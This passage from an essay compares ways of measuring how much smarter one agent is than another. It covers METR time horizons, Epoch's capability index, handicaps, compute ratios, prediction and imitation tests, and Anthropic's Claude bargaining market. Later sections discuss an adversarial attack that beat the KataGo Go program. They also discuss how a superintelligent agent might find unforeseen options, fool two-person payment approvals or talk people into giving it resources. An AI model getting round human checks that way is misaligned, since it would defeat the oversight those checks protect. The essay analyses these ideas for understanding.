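The ECI has a similar problem, because its logistic curve determines the distances. In the earlier example, the step from 50 to 88 percent was twice as large as the step from 27 to 50. METR has tried fitting its own data with the Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but flattens out more slowly. On that curve, the step from 50 to 88 percent would be 2.9 times as large as the step from 27 to 50. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since reasonable curves give charts that look much alike.

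The more serious worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers aim new ones at what the best current models can almost do. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it can fully do so only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, which is doubtful.

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October. Both measures could have the same distortion, although the two results seem to support each other. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived in 2024 along with reasoning models, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's longer tasks may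 also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones. Lewis calls this explanation for the faster growth "far from conclusive", and the arrival of reasoning models is an obvious alternative.

Equal steps on a scale matter most for claims about speed. Late in 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate relies on the slope of a capability index. The scale alone could produce a doubling only if its steps became twice as easy at that point, which would be a large distortion over a short stretch. A smaller acceleration would be harder to distinguish from an artefact of the scale.

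Epoch AI and METR can reply that their scales make successful predictions. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ECI predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. METR can add that it did not build the exponential trend into its method. It timed people, tested models, and found that better models could do tasks many times longer. Lewis accepts this as a real finding about tasks and objects only to treating the hours as amounts of intelligence. That seems right. METR's results support saying that Opus 4.6 can do tasks more than twice as long, but not that it is more than twice as smart.

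Some claims about the size of a gap hold on any scale that ranks the agents in the same order. The gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 must be larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.5 ranks between the other two. People can often roughly compare other gaps too. In one of Lewis's examples, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea. The gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly the larger one, although nobody has a unit of democracy.

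The history of the thermometer gives some hope of doing better. Early thermometers could show which of two things was hotter, but mercury and alcohol expand unevenly as they warm. So a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between, and nobody had a true temperature to check them against. Scientists improved their instruments and theories in turn until thermodynamics provided a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Lewis, who recommends Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* on this history, thinks AI researchers could follow the same path. They have some advantages over psychologists, since a model doesn't get tired and can be reset before every test.

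He isn't optimistic, though. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave only slightly different readings, while the measures of AI differ as much as a straight line differs from an exponential curve. AI researchers also have few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

### Handicaps

An older way to measure the gap between two Go or chess players is to give the weaker one a head start and increase it until the contest is even. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game begins, and amateur ranks are spaced so that each rank is worth roughly one stone. In chess, the stronger player can start without a pawn, a knight or even the queen, or take less time on the clock.

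A handicap is most useful when one side wins every game. If a chess engine beats a grandmaster 1,000 times in a row, we can be fairly confident that the grandmaster's chance of winning a game is below 0.3 percent. That means a lead of at least about 1,000 rating points, but the result would fit a lead of 5,000 just as well. We would learn little more from another thousand wins. With the right handicap, both sides win some games, and every game helps us estimate the gap.

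A gap that looks overwhelming in a winning record can look more modest when measured by handicap. In 2018 the Go program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, a two-stone head start and won. Amateurs two ranks apart usually play with the same handicap. Near the top, a small difference in quality is enough to decide almost every game, because strong players rarely give back an advantage.

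Recent chess matches show how much the result of a handicap match depends on the engine's approach. In 2020 the engine Komodo played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon without a knight and lost the match 5–1. The volunteers who develop the engine Leela Chess Zero have since made versions for playing with missing pieces, and the one that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a knight down it plays whichever line loses most slowly. The Leela versions instead choose moves that lead to complicated positions in which a person is likely to go wrong.

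A knight's worth of advantage therefore depends on how well the engine exploits human mistakes and on how long the human has to avoid them. It also describes only the two players involved. The Go expert who learned the ring attack beat a KataGo program after giving it nine stones, but that doesn't show the player was nine ranks better than KataGo at Go in general.

A handicap in one game can't be converted into a handicap in another. A knight has no equivalent in Go stones, because each is defined by the rules of its own game. Even within chess, a knight matters more to a grandmaster than to two beginners who will both lose several pieces by accident. A large enough handicap may also change what is being tested. Lewis raises this doubt about tournaments between top chess engines, which start from unbalanced positions because the engines would otherwise draw nearly every game. The engines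 would never have reached those positions themselves, so the results may measure something slightly different from skill at ordinary chess.

### Computing power and money

Computing power comes closer to a common unit, since the same operations can run a Go program or a language model. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much it improves play in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained many programs with the same general design as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

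Over much of the range, ten times the computing power added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two games in three. At that rate, a program with eight times as much would be about 450 points ahead and win about 93 percent of games. Jones also found that computing power used for training and computing power used for search during the game could replace each other. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

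With figures like these, a tester could report that program A plays as well as program B with eight times the computing power. That ratio has a true zero and a physical meaning, and it stays informative when A wins nearly all its games on equal terms. But the relationship between computing power and playing strength holds only for one design of program on one game. The ratio also stops being useful near perfect play, where more computing power can't produce more wins. And it can't measure the gap between two people, or between a person and a program, unless the tester uses another resource for the humans, such as time.

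Money can be a common measure for people and AI agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

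Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Newer models may do much better, and METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. Horizons measured in dollars will also change with wages and computing prices, even when the people and the models stay the same.

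### Reporting a gap

A description of a gap should first give the unit and whatever readers need to interpret it. For a time horizon, that includes the success rate, since the same model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at one success rate and 27 minutes at another. A claim about acceleration, or that one gap is larger than another, may hold when measured in minutes but not in doublings, so it helps to check both.

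The second is the population of agents and tasks used to build the scale. IQ points come from a sample of people and ECI points from a sample of AI models, so an IQ of 150 can't be compared with an ECI of 150. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds levels of human skill to an ECI-like scale, but calls putting people and AIs on a single axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

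The choice of tasks can greatly change the size of a gap. METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on its messiness scale of 0 to 16. Writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company figures to estimate 80 percent horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that difference may come from who does the timing, since the companies' staff know the work and METR's contractors don't. But even if familiarity accounted for a factor of ten, a threefold gap would remain.

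The conditions, including the harness, the time allowed and any handicap, come third. The uncertainty comes last, and it should be given for the gap as well as for each agent's score. METR calculates each model's interval separately by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve. To get an interval for the gap, a tester could use the same random sample for both models each time and record the ratio of their horizons. An unusually easy batch of tasks would then raise both horizons, and its effect on the ratio would mostly cancel out.

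A careful report on the two Claude models might read: "On METR's 228 mostly software tasks, Opus 4.6 has an even chance of completing tasks that take newly hired professionals about 12 hours. For Opus 4.5, the figure is about 5 hours. The Opus 4.6 figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours." *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests also putting samples of the two models' work side by side, which is a simpler way to show readers how much better one model is.

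## Predicting and imitating another agent as a test of who is smarter

Testers can also compare two agents by whether each can predict the other. On this view, A is smarter than B if A can predict what B will do but B can't predict what A will do.

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The game rewards only the ability to predict the opponent, which is little help in some other contests.

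Suppose the player who wants a mismatch shows heads 60 percent of the time. An opponent who chooses heads with probability q will match in 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) of the rounds, or 0.4 + 0.2q. An opponent who notices the habit will therefore choose heads every time and win 60 percent of the rounds. But if the player tosses a fair coin, the opponent's share is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is one half whatever q is, so no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than half the rounds.

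The coin-tosser can't expect to do better either, even against someone who always plays heads. To do better, a player has to act on a pattern in the other player's choices, which makes their own choices a little predictable too.

### Two machines at Bell Laboratories

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues at Bell Laboratories. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggests that machines that can adapt to changing surroundings might be useful to the telephone industry.

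*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines distinguished eight situations, according to whether a player had won the round before last, whether it then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it won the last round. Hagelbarger's machine classified its own play this way, and for each situation it kept a count, from −3 to +3, of whether repeating or changing would have won more often. If it had won its last two rounds in that situation, it followed the count. If it had won only one, it followed the count with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it chose at random. An opponent who worked out the machine's habits would therefore soon face random choices.

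Shannon's machine used about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory. For each of the eight situations, applied to the opponent's play, it recorded only whether the opponent had repeated or changed their choice the last two times. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon remarked that this was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to that of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. A character in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins by reading his opponents, while von Neumann's solution is to randomise.

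Shannon's machine beat everyone who played it using 16 bits of memory, two for each of eight situations, according to a book review in the South China Morning Post. The reviewer thinks it's a bit of a stretch to say that the machine outsmarted people. That seems fair, since it only exploited their habits, and any of them could have stopped it from winning by choosing by coin toss.

The two machines also played each other for several thousand games, with a third machine as umpire. Hagelbarger reported that Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both in software and ran ten games. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three games after 50 rounds, but Shannon's led in all ten after 100 rounds, by 55.8 to 44.2 on average. A newer program that searched the whole game for longer repeated patterns beat both machines, winning about 56 percent of rounds against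 Hagelbarger's and 57 percent against Shannon's.

### Predictors and evaders

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) turns matching pennies into a contest between computer programs. In every round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Each program can base its choice on all the earlier rounds. The predictor "learns" the evader if it wins every round from some point onward.

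Hibbard proved that for any limit on computing time, some predictor learns to predict every evader that stays within the limit. In round n, the predictor runs every evader program up to n digits long and discards any that doesn't reproduce the real evader's choices so far. It then predicts whatever the first remaining program would do next. A wrong program can cause only one error, because the predictor then discards it. Only finitely many programs come before the real evader's, so the errors eventually stop. An evader can use the same method to work out what the predictor will choose and do the opposite.

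A small version appears in Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), which limits the number of internal states an evader can have. An evader with one state has no memory, so its choice can depend only on the predictor's last choice. It has four possible strategies: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the last choice or reverse it. A predictor that starts with all four on its list makes at most three mistakes.

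No real computer could run the full version, because by round 100 the predictor would have to run more than 10^30 programs. But the proof shows that whichever side has enough extra computing power wins, and Hibbard calls the game an arms race. He also ran experiments with simple programs that recorded their opponent's behaviour in tables. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one, and under a broad range of settings one side permanently ended up with all the memory. Rewarding winners with memory makes this result likely, so the experiments mainly show that a larger table helps. When Hibbard had the programs make random choices more often, neither side could keep all the memory.

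Hibbard's 2011 paper defines an agent's intelligence as the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. Each level allows the evaders more computing time or more states. Hibbard wanted to give agents time to learn and to give credit for hard environments, which have almost no weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. Any agent with limited computing power has a finite level, because an evader with enough additional computing power can always evade its predictions.

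This measure judges a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow as the game goes on. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate this idea from the measure's particular way of assigning numbers to growth rates, which they consider somewhat arbitrary.

They also show that no procedure can always determine which of two predictors ranks higher. Their argument uses a poor predictor that always chooses 1, a better predictor, and any computer program. A third predictor chooses 1 until the program stops running, and from then on makes the same choices as the better one. The third predictor outranks the poor one only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can determine that for every program.

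Ordinary numbers may not be suitable as scores. For any endless list of functions, each growing faster than the last, another function outgrows them all. If every step along the list is worth at least one point, that function would need a score higher than every number. Alexander and Hibbard therefore try other number systems, as well as a scheme without scores that sorts predictors into nested classes. Predictors in one class beat every evader whose running time grows no faster than n², those in a narrower class do the same for n³, and so on.

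These measures ignore any finite number of mistakes. A predictor that is wrong for the first billion rounds and right in every later round counts as a success, even though it would lose to a weak opponent in any game short enough for people to play. Hibbard's version with limited states partly fixes this by also recording how many rounds the agent needed. Alexander and Hibbard accept that an agent could be poor at predicting sequences but very intelligent in other ways, and they don't claim that their measure is the only correct one.

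### A sequence to defeat any predictor

An agent trying to avoid being predicted can succeed without reacting to the predictor. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it always predicts incorrectly.

The proof builds the sequence one digit at a time. The predictor makes its first prediction before it has seen any digits, and the first digit is set to the opposite of that prediction. The predictor then sees that digit and predicts the next one, which is set the same way, and the process continues forever. Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. A computer can print the sequence, because the program needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its predictions.

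For example, suppose a predictor always names the digit that has appeared more often so far, and names 0 if there is a tie.

| Round | Digits so far | Prediction | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence simply alternates between 1 and 0. It defeats this predictor forever, although a young child could continue it.

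Making the predictor choose partly at random doesn't help, because the program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to name and write that one. The predictor then does no better than guessing. Zhu and Kinzel's *Anti-Predictable Sequences* (1998) had already shown that if a predictor beats chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, a predictor can succeed only by assuming that some sequences are more likely than others.

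Legg also showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself, so no simple program can be a powerful general predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually gets every computable pattern right. Ray Solomonoff's theoretical method, which considers every program that might have produced the data, is universally reliable, but no computer can run it. If one could, Legg's construction would produce a sequence that the method could not learn to predict.

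Alan Turing discussed a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Mathematicians had proved that for any machine of a certain kind, there are questions it can't answer correctly, and some people took this as proof that humans are superior. Turing replied that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer has outdone only that machine, not all machines. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but there might also be other machines cleverer than those people, and so on.

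Predictors behave as Turing described. Alexander and Hibbard note that for any predictor, it is easy to build another that learns all the same evaders and at least one more, so no predictor is best. Every predictor also fails on some sequence, so the existence of such a sequence can't show that a particular predictor is stupid. It would be more informative to know whether the predictor is likely to meet that sequence and whether other predictors can handle it.

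### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, or those of a lesser grandmaster. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what such a player can then mean by believing that Kasparov is the better player. The weak player would guess the same next move for both, the best one he can find, but he can predict that Kasparov will probably win. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive.

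If A is smarter than B, B may still foresee the outcome of a contest between them, including B's own defeat, but B can't foresee the moves that lead to it. For example, a chess player who could reliably predict Kasparov's moves could play them, and would be as good at chess as Kasparov.

Some readers objected that many unintelligent things also have predictable outcomes even when their steps are unpredictable. A pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can predict its path off the bumpers. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* made the same point about tossing a coin many times, which will give close to 50 percent heads although no single toss is predictable. Another reader mentioned a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees even though nobody knows when it will turn on the heating.

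We can separate these cases by putting an obstacle in the way. If a street is closed, the friend takes another route and still reaches the airport. If someone blocks the hole, the pinball comes to rest somewhere else. The thermostat can adjust for a cold night or a crowded room, so it pursues a goal in a limited sense, but it can't do anything about a broken heater. The more kinds of obstacle an agent can overcome, the better the evidence that it is intelligent.

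Being unable to predict a machine's moves doesn't make someone less intelligent than the machine. Shannon's *Computers and Automata* (1953) describes a machine that he and E. F. Moore designed to play the board game Hex. It treated the pieces as electric charges and chose its moves from the resulting field. When it moved first, it won about 70 percent of its games against people. Its designers knew exactly how it worked, yet it often surprised them with odd-looking moves that proved sound. But it could only play Hex, and it was weak in the endgame.

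### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict (Arbital, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*).

The definition covers both estimates and actions. An agent's estimates are efficient, even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as the observer can't tell in advance whether they will be too high or too low. Share prices are the standard example. A large company's share price may well be 10 percent too high, but hardly anyone can reliably predict that a month ahead. Anyone who could would sell the shares, which would push the price down.

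An agent's actions are efficient relative to an observer if they serve the agent's goals at least as well as any alternative the observer can think of. When a chess engine makes a strange move, an ordinary player should assume that the move is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to study the position may have good reason to disagree, so the same engine can be efficient relative to one person and not another. Market prices are efficient only as estimates, because a market doesn't choose between plans. Companies do choose between plans, but they don't do so efficiently. Arbital points out that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive after years of mistakes that many investors had recognised.

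An agent can win nearly every game without being efficient. The Go program KataGo beat people almost every time, but an amateur who had learned the ring attack could predict its mistake before the game began.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that efficiency roughly means being smarter in every way, while an AI system can be valuable or dangerous even if it is smarter in only some ways. The reply is that the concept is still useful for testing predictions. If someone predicts that a vastly intelligent machine will follow a certain plan, and a person can think of a better plan in five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong.

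### Ordering agents by imitation

An agent that understands another well enough to predict it might also be able to impersonate it. In *What is Intelligence?*, a post from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Mitropolsky (2026) proposes ranking agents by their ability to impersonate one another. The idea comes from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.

To compare A with B, the tester makes B the judge. B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B, and then guesses which. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B guesses correctly in at most 50 percent of conversations, plus a small margin such as 5 percentage points. A is strictly more intelligent if it can pass as B but B can't pass as A.

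The reasoning is that if B can't tell A from itself, A must be able to do everything B can, at least as far as B can judge. Mitropolsky also argues that publicity would improve the test, because models that had read about it might learn to ask one another harder questions. Ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, become less reliable when their questions end up in training data.

Imitation, like dominance, leaves many pairs of agents unranked, so Mitropolsky can't be right that any two agents are comparable. Someone who speaks only Finnish and someone who speaks only Thai would each immediately detect the other's attempt at imitation, so neither would rank above the other. The imitation test also gives a lot of weight to peculiar skills, since a person who can't multiply ten-digit numbers quickly can't pass as a pocket calculator.

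Another difficulty is that A might fool B, and B might fool C, while C spots a flaw in A's performance that B would have missed. Mitropolsky proves this can't happen among a special class of agents if the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. These agents sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and their imitations don't depend on the earlier conversation. B can then ask its partner to imitate C, and have its copy play C and look for flaws in the result. If A's imitation of C were worse than B's, B would catch it. The proof also assumes that the agents are competent enough to try this, and Mitropolsky is still looking for more natural conditions.

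### Unpredictable without being clever

An agent that decides everything by tossing a coin can't predict other agents, and they can't predict it. Under the definition at the start of this section, neither it nor the other agent is then smarter, whether the other agent is a toddler or a chess champion.

Instead of flipping a coin, the agent could read out the digits in a book of a million random digits, in order. Its behavior would be extremely complex but involve no chance. Anyone with a copy of the book could predict every digit, while anyone else could only guess, so the test would show who has the book rather than who is smarter. Once the agent finished the book and started again, even a simple program that looks for repetition could predict every digit. Legg notes that simple predictors can learn repeating patterns far more complex than themselves.

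Giving an agent a goal helps to show whether it is smart or just random. If coin tosses determine one side's moves in a chess game, nobody can predict the moves, but that side will predictably lose. Even a beginner can often suggest a better move, so the coin isn't efficient relative to the beginner. The coin is harder to distinguish from a clever player in matching pennies, because tossing a coin is the best way to play against a strong opponent. But against someone who always plays heads, a clever player soon wins every round, while the coin still wins about half. A tester who wants to tell the coin from the clever player should therefore include some weak opponents.

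Ranking by imitation handles the coin easily, because anyone who has a coin can imitate it, but it does worse with the book. When the agent with the book is the judge, it can ask its partner for digit number 5,012. Another copy of the agent will know the answer, but an impostor without the book has only one chance in ten of guessing it, however intelligent it is. The agent would therefore never rank below anyone without the book, even if it could do nothing but look up digits. Mitropolsky suggests letting the impostor question a copy of the agent before the test. That would help the impostor learn the agent's habits and style, but it couldn't learn a million random digits unless it had time to ask for them all.

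## Judging where the smarter side can outwit the other

A grandmaster can't beat a ten-year-old at noughts and crosses once the child has learned to block. The grandmaster may be smarter and harder to predict, but the game is too simple for either to matter. To judge whether a lead in intelligence will bring victory in a particular domain, it helps to ask five questions:

- Is there a ceiling on good play, and can the weaker side reach it?
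- How much of the result is luck, and how many rounds will there be?
- How many levels of skill are there above the weaker side?
- Can anyone predict events far enough ahead to plan for them?
- Can the smarter side use options that the other never considered?

### Ceilings

Noughts and crosses has so few positions that most people can learn to play it perfectly, and a perfect player never loses. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky accepts that even a machine far better than people at nearly everything else could only draw against such a player.

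Checkers, or draughts, also has a ceiling, but a much higher one. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, and dozens of computers worked on it almost continuously from 1989. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The work drew on a program called Chinook. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007), the champion Marion Tinsley beat Chinook in 1992 but had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994. In Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Jonathan Schaeffer, the project's leader, said that nobody alive can win a game against the full program, though a person who played perfectly could still draw.

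A ceiling on how well a game can be played protects the weaker side only if that side can play close to it. Someone who plays checkers at family gatherings will lose to Chinook every time, even though the game has been proven to be a draw under perfect play. But the weaker side doesn't always need skill to reach the ceiling. In matching pennies, a player can break even on average by tossing a coin. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter can be sure of half by cutting evenly, however clever the other child is. People who expect to face smarter opponents can sometimes ask for rules like these.

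### Luck

Suppose the better player wins 55 percent of games, with no draws. After n games, that player's lead in wins over losses averages 0.1n, while luck typically moves the lead up or down by about √n. After 100 games both figures are 10, so the weaker player is still ahead fairly often. After 270 games the average lead is 27 and the typical effect of luck is about 16, so the better player has a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

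| Better player's chance of winning each game | Games needed for a 95% chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |

A small lead in skill can therefore matter much more over many rounds than in a single one. A trading firm that is right 51 percent of the time will almost certainly come out ahead over tens of thousands of equal bets. A general with a 55 percent chance of winning the only battle of a war still has a 45 percent chance of losing the war.

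The weaker side should usually prefer a few rounds with high stakes, and the stronger side many rounds with low ones. This is one reason to be careful with stories about a clever person who won a single big gamble, because somebody less clever might have been almost as likely to win it.

### Depth

Some games have many more levels of skill than others. One way to count them is to start with a beginner, find a player who beats the beginner three times in four, then one who beats that player three times in four, and so on up to the best play known. Each step is about 190 Elo points. If a chess beginner is rated about 500 and the strongest humans about 2,800, there are roughly 12 steps between them. The best engines add several more, though they play people too rarely to know exactly how many. Noughts and crosses has only a few steps between random moves and perfect play, and most ten-year-olds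 already play it perfectly.

How far one side can outwit the other in a contest depends on how many steps of skill there are above the weaker side. Chess has far fewer steps above a grandmaster than above a beginner. Luck reduces the number of steps, just as it shrinks rating gaps, and longer matches restore some of them.

A rating list goes no higher than its best player, so it can't show how much stronger a player could be. Nobody could have predicted from the ratings of human Go players that a program would one day give one of the best of them a two-stone handicap and win.

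Most activities outside games have no rating list, but a rough substitute is to compare how well experienced people and newcomers do on the same problem. If the experienced people do hardly any better, the activity either has few levels of skill or involves so much luck that skill barely affects the result. A very intelligent newcomer might still find a level that no experienced person has reached, but the comparison gives no reason to expect it.

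### Limits of prediction

Many plans depend on predicting what will happen, and some events are unpredictable for everyone. Heninger (2023) works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In this simplified pinball game, there are three round disks, no friction and no slope, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

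If the ball arrives slightly off course, the curved edge of a disk sends it away at a slightly wrong angle, and the error grows as the ball travels to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between disks and R is their radius. With disks 5 centimetres apart and 2 centimetres in radius, that is a factor of 5. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming more precisely than the width of an atom.

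By the same arithmetic, a better player gains little. A player who can aim to within a hundredth of a millimetre loses track of the ball by about the fifth bounce, and one with 100,000 times that precision can follow it for only about seven more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the limits that chaos places on prediction to question the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. Their argument works for tasks that consist of prediction. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but argues that such limits wouldn't stop a machine from outsmarting humanity.

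Pinball itself supports this reply. Heninger points out that professionals score most of their points by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly suggests asking a machine for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. An army that must land on a beach next month, for example, can't know what the weather will be, but it can prepare for several dates and choose one when the three-day forecast arrives.

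Chaos therefore protects the weaker side most when neither side can avoid it or wait for it to pass, because the outcome then depends largely on luck.

### Options the other side never considered

The answers so far assume that both sides know what moves are available. Yudkowsky separates narrow domains, where this is roughly true, from rich ones. In *Rich domain*, he calls a domain rich relative to us if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if we don't know enough about how it works to be certain that no one could achieve a given goal. He lists some domains from narrow to rich: noughts and crosses, chess and Go as pure sets of rules, then noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

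Real-world noughts and crosses comes after Go because a player can do things that aren't in the rules. A player who badly wanted to win could distract the opponent, bribe the referee or secretly alter the board. The limit on skill that protects the ten-year-old holds only if both players do nothing but mark the grid.

In the most extreme case, the weaker side wouldn't recognise a winning plan even after seeing it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They could understand bringing in cold water from the river, but if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they wouldn't know the physics.

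An agent can find an unexpected option without being smarter overall. Yudkowsky mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a design and keeps the ones that help. It was supposed to produce a circuit that ticked like a clock, but it arranged the transistors into a radio instead. The program had no information about radios and got there by trying arrangements that no engineer would have thought of. The adversary that beat KataGo at Go also tried options that a person would not have thought of.

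Yudkowsky claims that almost all real situations are rich, because so many things affect one another. This is a persuasive warning against overconfidence. Anyone who says that a clever opponent has no way to win has to be sure that the list of possible moves is complete, and it hardly ever is outside mathematics. But a rich situation may not contain a winning move, and the smarter side may not find one in time. People also work hard to narrow rich situations. For example, chess organisers search players for phones, and banks require two people to approve a large payment.

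### What cleverness can't supply

Even a brilliant plan may need things that thinking can't provide. One is information. If two diseases cause the same symptoms and are equally common, even the best doctor will be right only half the time until a test distinguishes them. Another is time for experiments. A genius might design a better drug in an afternoon, but observing its effects after two years still takes two years. A plan may also require money, machinery or soldiers, and a large enough handicap in any of them can outweigh an advantage in skill, as starting without a knight can in chess.

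Institutions limit clever people too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should stay in charge of, and argues that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a published debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a company called UberTool whose costs are about to fall so far that it could take over most industries, and asks what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answers that the company would need something as important as the invention of animal brains or human brains.

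These limits vary in strength. A clever agent may need fewer experiments because it learns more from each one, and it can sometimes talk people into handing over information or money. A bank's rule that two people must approve a payment is much easier to get round than a law of physics, because somebody might fool both people. To predict the outcome of a contest, we therefore have to ask which resource the smarter side lacks and whether it could get it from the people it is dealing with.

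### Bargaining between unequal models

Negotiation is a good test outside board games because it is richer than chess and the result is a price. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them, with no human approving the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of this market, run in parallel with the same people. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

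For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, barely noticed their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated its deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus's deals. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. With so few people, that split is consistent with no preference, but also with three in four people preferring Opus, so the fairness ratings are better evidence.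 Participants also saw the results of all four markets, whereas someone who sells a bicycle normally doesn't learn what a better negotiator would have got for it.

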